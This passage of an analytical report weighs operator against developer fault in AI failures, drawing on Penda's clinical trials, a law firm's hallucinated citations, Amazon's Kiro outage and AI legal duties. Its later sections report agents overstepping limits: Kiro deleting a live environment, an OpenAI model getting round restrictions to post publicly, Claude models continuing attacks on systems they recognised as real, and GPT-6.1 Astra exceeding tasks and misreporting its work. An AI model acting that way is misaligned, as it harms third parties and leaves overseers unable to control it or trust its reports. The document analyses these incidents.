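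Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives or enforcement, because they wanted to test the tool under everyday conditions. The evidence is too thin to conclude that the tool failed to help patients because the coaching had stopped. The paper doesn't give a left-in-red rate, and a clinician who follows half of the advice may well turn a red alert yellow, which Penda's measure would have counted as a success. The consultation times give this explanation some support. In the first study, visits took a median of 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without. In the trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups, so clinicians were apparently not spending much extra time on the alerts, unless the two studies measured time differently.

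The two studies also weren't independent. Penda has only a little over 100 clinical officers, so many of those in the trial's comparison group had probably used AI Consult until a few days earlier. The first study found that clinicians learned from the tool, since the share of their visits that triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35%. If clinicians in the comparison group kept those habits, the trial underestimates the tool's benefit. The trial also used a slightly different model, a later release of GPT-4o.

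### Why fewer errors may not mean healthier patients

The trial's result is compatible with the first study's, because most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does. Doctors found treatment errors in about half of the visits in the first study, but treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the trial. If treatment errors caused all of those failures and AI Consult prevented 13% of the errors, the failure rate would fall from 2% to about 1.74%. Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. To detect the smaller fall, they would have needed roughly 85,000 patients, or nearly 130,000 with their allowance for patients who share a clinician. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to find a meaningful difference.

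Another difficulty is that the doctors in both studies judged care from the written record. A clinician who listens to a child's chest but doesn't write it down appears to have made an error. A reminder to write it down removes the apparent error without changing the child's care. In the first study, the largest improvement was in history and examination, where this is most likely to happen. Korom and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate the same kind of records, and its ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the doctors' ratings. They acknowledge that a language model may rate notes more highly when another language model helped write them.

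Some benefits would also take longer than two weeks to appear. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. A yellow alert flagged his high heart rate, she listened to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect. If she had diagnosed a cold and sent him home, he might well have seemed fine on day 14.

Patients' behaviour is also a poor guide to whether clinicians prescribe appropriately. In the first study, 12.3% of patients who got only appropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 7.9% of those who got inappropriate ones. Many patients presumably expect a prescription and are dissatisfied without one. A clinic that judged its clinicians by how many patients went elsewhere would encourage them to prescribe unnecessary antibiotics.

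The records improved in both studies, so an operator can be fairly confident about that result. The effect on patients' health is still uncertain. The trial's estimates range from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more, which is compatible with a modest benefit but not a large one.

### Training on its own

Training without follow-up achieved rather little at Penda, where the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors in the first month could have been chance. An older experiment that did randomise training got a worse result. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They gave about half of them a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. Consultants without AI reached the right answer 84.5% of the time, compared with 70% for those with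 GPT-4 and 60% for those who also had a short training in how to use it.

With about 125 people in each group, the ten-point gap between trained and untrained users could be due to chance. The training also taught people how to write good prompts, which is a different skill from recognising a bad answer, and it may have made them more confident but no more careful. The experiment shows that an operator can't assume a course will lower error rates, but not that training in general raises them.

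A course in critical evaluation might work better, but the Pakistani doctors in Qazi's first trial had all taken one, and planted errors still lowered their scores. With no untrained doctors for comparison, the trial doesn't show whether the course helped.

### A law firm with strict rules

Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street law firm, had most of the safeguards a consultant would recommend. According to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*, its lawyers must complete two training modules before they get access to generative AI, and the firm verifies that they have. In the training, the firm warns them about invented citations and tells them to "trust nothing and verify everything". Firm policy forbids using AI output without independently checking it.

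In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a bankruptcy judge in Manhattan for a court filing with false citations that AI had produced. An opposing law firm had found them. The Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* reports 42 inaccuracies, though other reports give different counts. The firm admitted that the people who prepared the document had not followed its AI policy and that a second review had missed the invented citations, according to CNA's *Sullivan & Cromwell law firm apologizes for AI 'hallucinations' in court filing*.

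The second review was the firm's ordinary check of legal citations. According to the firm's letter, quoted in Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*, this check also missed other errors. Those seem to have been at least partly human mistakes, so the reviewers didn't fail only because AI errors are unusually convincing. They may have done the check badly or in a hurry, and the firm didn't explain which in its letter. *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that the document was an emergency motion, so time was probably short.

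The firm didn't let lawyers open the tool until they had taken the training course. But it only instructed them to verify citations, which is the step that catches false ones. Jason Lemkin's code freeze on Replit was also only an instruction. The firm could have required a program to look up every cited case in a legal database before anyone filed the document. That would catch cases that don't exist, although a person would still have to check whether the real ones support the argument.

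One incident can't show that the firm's policy was useless, since the training may have prevented errors in other documents. A count of incidents can't show it either. *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype* (Mukunda, 2026) mentions a database of similar cases that grew from about 90 entries to 1,333 in a year, but many of these cases involve small firms or people without a lawyer, and wider use of AI could account for much of the growth.

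Judges have had the same trouble in their own offices. In 2025, two US federal judges admitted that their staff had used AI to draft court orders containing errors, and that the orders had gone out without the usual review, according to Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025). One of them, Julien Neals, had banned generative AI for legal research and drafting, but FedScoop reports that the ban was only verbal until he later put it in writing. A written rule is clearer, but it can still be broken, as Sullivan & Cromwell's was.

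### Rules and habits

Herrmann (2026) argues in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* that management's rules take effect only as far as they become part of everyday practice. Everyday practice consists mostly of conventions, which are habits that members of a group expect of one another. People keep to a convention because they have learned from experience that it helps the group get its work done. A manager can publish a rule quickly, but conventions develop gradually, largely through informal conversation.

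This account is theoretical, but it fits Penda's experience well. In the first month, resolving red alerts was only a recommendation from training. Afterwards, colleagues talked about it, coaches asked about it, and each clinician knew how they compared with the others. Herrmann would presumably also expect the problem with note-taking. The tool was designed for clinicians who wrote their notes during the visit. Some had a long-standing habit of writing them later, and no rule about alerts could work until that habit changed.

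### The Uber crash

Staff can get into the habit of breaking a rule when nobody checks whether they follow it. In March 2018, one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. Uber prohibited drivers from using phones in its cars, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had been looking at her phone, which was playing a television show.

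The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The main protection against this kind of failure was therefore a person watching the road. But that person had to monitor a machine that usually drove well, and automation bias makes it hard to stay attentive for hours.

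Cameras inside Uber's cars recorded the drivers, so Uber could have checked whether they were watching the road, but the NTSB's 2019 report found that managers rarely looked at the recordings. A few months before the crash, the company had also cut the crew from two people to one. The second person had other duties, but their presence was also a check that no written policy mentioned, because a driver is much less likely to watch television with a colleague in the next seat.

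The NTSB gave the driver's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing factors, and traced them to an inadequate safety culture. Kroll and colleagues likewise look for the causes of accidents in the organisation as well as in the person at the controls. The crash doesn't show how many other drivers used their phones, but Uber could have estimated this by watching a random sample of its recordings.

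### Time and rewards

Following a rule usually takes time, and operators don't always provide it. In the first Penda study, visits with AI Consult took 3.4 minutes longer, or about a quarter more time. The extra time was concentrated in visits with many checks, which suggests that clinicians spent it responding to the model. If a clinician's day is already full, a quarter more time per visit means a fifth fewer patients. Njeri's team sees five or six patients an hour. If a clinic judges its staff by the length of the queue and also tells them to resolve every red alert, the two demands conflict, and the queue is more visible to staff. The company that told its engineers to double their output put its code reviewers in a similar position.

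Rewards for following rules carry a different risk. AI Consult's only input is what the clinician types, so a clinician who wants a better left-in-red rate can clear some alerts just by adding a sentence to the notes. Penda's independent raters found fewer errors, which is somewhat reassuring, but they too saw only the notes. Pressure to clear alerts could also lead clinicians to follow the few that are wrong. At Penda, about 4% of red alerts were unsafe or inappropriate and 92% were acceptable, so following more of them would probably have done more good than harm. An operator with a less accurate model would have to be more careful about what it rewards.

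Suppose the airline requires its clerks to open the customer's booking before they approve a refund. A training course would explain why. The airline could also record how often each clerk opens the booking and show clerks their own figures, as Penda did, or disable the approval button until the booking is open. Under either measure, a clerk could still open the booking without reading it, so the airline would also need to test clerks with planted errors and give them enough time per request to find the errors.

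## Telling the operator's faults from the model's

Suppose the clerks follow every rule and the airline's assistant still pays a $900 refund to a customer who isn't entitled to it. The airline complains that the model is unreliable, and the developer replies that the airline set it up badly. They may both be right, because they are answering different questions:

- Would another model have failed under the same settings?
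- Would this model have failed under better settings?

"Settings" here means everything the operator controls, such as instructions, records, permissions and checks.

| Another model, same settings | This model, better settings | What the failure depended on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Works | The settings | Nobody gave the assistant the fare rules |
| Works | Fails | The model | The model misreads dates, whatever the prompt |
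| Works | Works | Both together | A gullible model can pay large refunds without approval |
| Fails | Fails | Something that neither change would fix | A forged death certificate fools every model and every clerk |

If both answers are yes, the case may be too hard for any arrangement the airline could have made. But the airline may instead have two separate faults, each enough to cause the failure on its own. If the fare rules are missing and the model also misreads dates, fixing only one of these faults won't prevent the failure.

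The questions are vague until someone specifies which settings and which model to compare against. Turning the assistant off would count as a better setting, because it prevents every failure, and another model might have got this case right by luck. A fair comparison uses a model the airline could have bought for the job and settings a careful airline would have chosen with what it knew at the time.

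A model can also handle the same request differently each time, so the airline should replay the case many times and compare failure rates. Suppose the assistant pays the wrong refund in 10% of the replays. Switching to another model lowers that rate to 1%, and so does keeping the original model but setting a firm limit on refunds. The developer can then truthfully claim that better settings would have prevented 90% of these failures, and the airline can say the same of a better model. The two figures add up to 180%, so they can't be shares of the blame.

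Companies rarely publish replays of this kind, and outsiders usually have to guess the answers from incident reports.

### The AWS outage of December 2025

Amazon sells a coding agent called Kiro, which its own engineers also use. In mid-December 2025, an outage hit Cost Explorer, a service that lets customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, track their spending. The outage affected one of the two AWS regions in mainland China.

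The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, published in February 2026, cites four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had let the agent Kiro make certain changes, it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the outage had lasted 13 hours. Employees said the company's AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which was normally required. A senior employee called this outage and another one "small but entirely foreseeable".

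Amazon replied that this was "user error, not AI error" and called the involvement of AI a coincidence. In its public rebuttal, it blamed a misconfigured role (a set of access rights) and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The company told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

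The two accounts have a lot in common. Amazon accepts that an AI tool was involved, that access was too broad and that a service went down. The newspaper's sources accept that the outage was small and that the engineers had let the agent work without intervention. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. Amazon's rebuttal calls the interruption "brief" but gives no duration to compare with the 13 hours.

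The main disagreement is about the other outage. In its rebuttal, Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but the Financial Times quotes the company as blaming user error "in both instances". An AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. So there were apparently two incidents involving AI tools, but only one in AWS.

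Kiro would almost certainly not have done the same damage if its role had not allowed it to delete a live environment. Requiring a second person's approval would also have helped, provided that this person read the plan and rejected it. Amazon is therefore right that its access controls were a cause. Access controls were also a cause of the Replit deletion.

Amazon offers little evidence for its claim that the deletion was "not AI error". The misconfigured role made the deletion possible, but it doesn't explain why Kiro chose to delete. An engineer with the same role could also have deleted the environment, so judging Kiro's choice requires knowing how often an engineer, or another model, would have done the same. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no figures. Deleting and rebuilding is an ordinary way to repair a disposable test copy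 but a reckless way to repair a service that customers are using, and neither side has published what information Kiro had about which of these it was dealing with.

After the outage, AWS trained staff and made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, the ones customers use. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* argues that adding these safeguards only afterwards is somewhat at odds with the "user error" explanation. Whether the two conflict depends on who counts as the user. Peer review is a sensible remedy for careless access, so it fits Amazon's explanation well enough. But an individual engineer doesn't decide whether the company requires a second approval, so if the mistake was not requiring one, management made it.

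Skipping a review, as Amazon's engineers did, is common. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-checking software. In that survey, 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project.

### The outages of March 2026

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site went down for nearly six hours, one of several outages within about a week. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note for a meeting of the company's retail engineers. The note described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to the newspaper, the note also required junior and mid-level engineers to have a more senior engineer approve any AI-assisted change. In a second rebuttal, Amazon disputed much of the coverage.

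| Claim in the press | Amazon's answer | What stands |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written code caused several outages | One incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code | One incident involved AI advice; there is no public evidence of faulty AI-written code |
| Amazon held a special meeting about AI failures | It was a routine weekly meeting | The meeting was a regular one, but a senior vice-president asked staff to attend, which is normally optional |
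| AI-assisted changes now need senior sign-off | False | Unresolved |
| The outages involved AWS | False | The March outages were in the retail business |

Amazon specifically denies the sign-off rule, saying that junior and mid-level engineers do not need a senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). The note may have contained a proposal that Amazon never adopted, or a rule for only some teams. Until someone publishes the note, the rule is a poor example of what a large operator does, and it is no evidence that sign-off reduces errors.

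Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, also relays a report that someone deleted the reference to generative AI from the document before the meeting. That person may have been hiding an embarrassing cause or correcting a mistake about the cause. Roytburg relays another report that the same senior vice-president, Dave Treadwell, wrote of adding "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the site.

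By Amazon's account, the one incident that involved AI began when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Another model would probably have given similar advice after reading the same page, and the same model would probably have given better advice from an up-to-date page. The operator's setup therefore looks like the main cause, much as in Pan, Hong and Xie's example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure.

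Amazon goes further and says that the cause was "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with its own description. Amazon doesn't describe what the engineer saw, but advice drawn from the wiki page may have given no hint of the page's age, which the engineer might have noticed by opening it. The company also admits that its systems let the mistake have a wider impact than it should have.

### Agents that broke clear instructions

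Better settings would probably have prevented both incidents that Amazon describes. Other failures in 2026 happened even though the operator had given the agent a clear instruction.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company designed to work by itself for very long periods. In an internal test, OpenAI gave the model a public benchmark task and told it to post its results only to Slack. The benchmark's own instructions asked participants to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and, after about an hour, found a way around the restrictions that should have kept it from posting there.

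Earlier models gave up on the public submission when they met such restrictions, so another model would not have failed under the same settings. But the earlier models may not have been more obedient. OpenAI describes them as less persistent and says they did not manage to find a weakness. A weaker model can look safer merely because it is less able to break the rules, so an operator who upgrades can't assume that the same restrictions will stop the new model.

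Better restrictions would also have prevented the post, but OpenAI didn't know about the weakness until the model found it. The company paused internal use and changed the model and the settings. It had noticed that its models remembered instructions less well in long sessions, so it trained this one to remember them better. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session, because steps that look acceptable individually may add up to something nobody would approve.

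OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. But OpenAI gives no rates, and the model doesn't always repeat its misconduct in a replay, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a case in which the operator made the first mistake. Anthropic tests its models' hacking ability by asking them to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems,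 affecting a total of three organisations. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

The correct setting would have prevented all six cases. The models' conduct also contributed, in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real but continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. An internal research model worked out that its target was real and stopped, but only after breaking in.

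It seems that a better setting would have prevented the part of the attack that came after those signs appeared, and that a model like the newest one might have too. Another model would probably not have prevented the initial break-in, because all three got that far. The comparison between models is weak, though. Each faced a different scenario, and Anthropic itself cautions that this was not a controlled experiment.

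Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). Like Amazon and xAI, it has a commercial reason to prefer an explanation that doesn't blame its product. But it concedes that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, and that closer checks of the connections and live monitoring of the logs could have revealed the problem earlier.

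Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That figure doesn't measure how often Claude attacks real systems when it can reach them, because Anthropic doesn't give the number of runs in which the connection was open.

### Different models under the same test

The first question is easier to answer when someone gives several models the same test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with simulated hacking tasks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports how often three OpenAI models completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people rely on. GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. GPT-5.5 never did so in a smaller set of tests.

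Some of the prompts said that anything not listed as a target was out of bounds, and Astra sometimes attacked anyway. In some runs, it reasoned that an action was outside the permitted scope and then justified it as harmless or not explicitly forbidden. Clearer wording would therefore not have fully solved the problem.

Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so part of the gap between the models may come from Astra's greater ability. AISI also ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and it notes that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation. OpenAI reports that in its own evaluations, GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results could be correct, since the tests differ. An airline would have to test the models on its own tasks, with its own limits in place.

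Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that AISI had earlier documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, most of them by Mythos 5 and two involving GPT-5.6 Sol. Without the number of runs for each model, those counts don't show which one is more likely to misbehave.

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October as planned. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Inaccurate accounts are a particular problem for operators whose supervisors rely on the agent's summary.

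Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also improved in being less likely to stop before finishing a task, and that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the right balance was hard to find. An agent must persist through some obstacles to be useful, but if it always persists, it will sometimes go past a limit. The developer sets this balance in training. An operator can add limits but can't easily train the model not to go too far. OpenAI spared operators this problem by withholding the model, though the reports give no failure rates to show how large the problem was.

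Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a different OpenAI model, which was supposed to work offline, used a gap in the network restrictions to reach a public chatbot during training on September 20. A monitor alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the company didn't stop the run until about two and a half hours later. The incident could not have begun without both the model's conduct and the gap, and its length depended on how quickly the operator acted.

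### Invented facts

Language models also state things that are untrue, such as a refund rule the airline never had or the court cases in Sullivan & Cromwell's filing. Every model does this to some extent, and better settings reduce it but don't eliminate it. It is the most common example of a failure that can be both the operator's fault and the model's.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace hallucination to how developers train and test models. A model learns spelling easily because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern reveals an obscure person's birthday. If a fifth of such birthdays appear only once in the training data, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least a fifth of them wrong after this initial training. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks give no credit for that answer, so a model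 that always guesses scores higher than one that admits ignorance.

OpenAI, where most of these researchers worked, published figures for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Neither model could search the web.

| | GPT-5 thinking mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right (%) | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong (%) | 26 | 75 |
| Declined to answer (%) | 52 | 1 |

The two models knew about equally much, but one gave wrong answers almost three times as often. The developer caused that difference. These rates are from 2025, so they are not a guide to the newest models. They are also much higher than an operator would see on ordinary questions, because the test was built from questions that an earlier model tended to get wrong.

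An operator can let the model consult the right documents and tell it when to decline to answer. Suppose a right answer earns the airline one point, a wrong one loses nine, and passing the customer to a clerk counts as zero. If the model is right with probability *q*, answering is worth *q* − 9(1 − *q*) on average, which is positive only when *q* is above 90%. Kalai and colleagues suggest putting a confidence threshold like this in the instructions. This works only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Even then, an assistant that answers only when it is 90% sure may be wrong in up to a tenth of the hardest cases it takes on.

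### Blame for the nearest person

When an automated system fails, people often blame whoever was closest to it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft. Reports of the crash emphasised the pilots' errors more than the automation that had left them out of practice.

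The Uber crash in Tempe fits the pattern. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminally charging the company, but later charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had broken a rule, so some of the blame was surely hers. But Uber had left her alone in a job that people do badly and had rarely checked on its drivers.

Elish relies on case studies, which show how blame can shift to the wrong person but not how often it does. Her argument also doesn't excuse the organisation that operates the system, which chose where to deploy it, what it could do and how many people would watch it. Dietterich concludes that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation can't be highly reliable, which puts responsibility on the people who decide whether to deploy it. The airline can stop its assistant from handling bereavement fares, a decision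 the clerk at the screen usually can't make.

That reply is convincing only if the company had the information to choose well. A business that bought access to Claude in August 2025 could not have known about the routing error on Anthropic's servers, because Anthropic had not yet found it.

Amazon's phrase "user error" is ambiguous in this way because it could refer to one engineer with too many permissions or to the company that granted them. According to the Financial Times, Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and closely tracked their use of it. Management had therefore encouraged engineers to use these tools before it required a second person to review their access to production systems.

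### How the law divides duties

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided who was responsible for a chatbot's mistake. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the lower fare within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after the journey, and Air Canada refused to pay.

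Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also found that a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

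The tribunal didn't need the two-part test, because the customer was entitled to compensation whether the fault lay with the model or its instructions. Air Canada provided no information about what kind of chatbot it was, so the decision doesn't show whether another model or better instructions would have given the right answer. Whether the airline could recover the money from its supplier would depend on their contract. A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts.

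The EU AI Act assigns duties before anything goes wrong, but only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Article 14 mainly concerns the developer, which has to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its outputs and stop it. The article names automation bias and calls for overseers to remain aware of it. Judging from the trained doctors in Qazi's first trial, awareness alone is a weak safeguard.

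Under Article 26, an operator must follow the developer's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data suit the system's purpose. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months and, if a serious risk appears, suspend use and inform the developer. Under Article 25, an operator that substantially modifies a high-risk system also takes on the developer's duties.

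A single failure can therefore put both the operator and the developer in breach. If a hospital ignores alerts whose meaning the developer never explained, neither is excused by the other's breach. But the Act sets no minimum detection rate, so an operator could appoint a trained reviewer and still catch very few errors.

Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect six days earlier and postponed them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The airline's refund assistant would probably not fall under either article even then, because the Act's list of high-risk uses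 doesn't include refunds.
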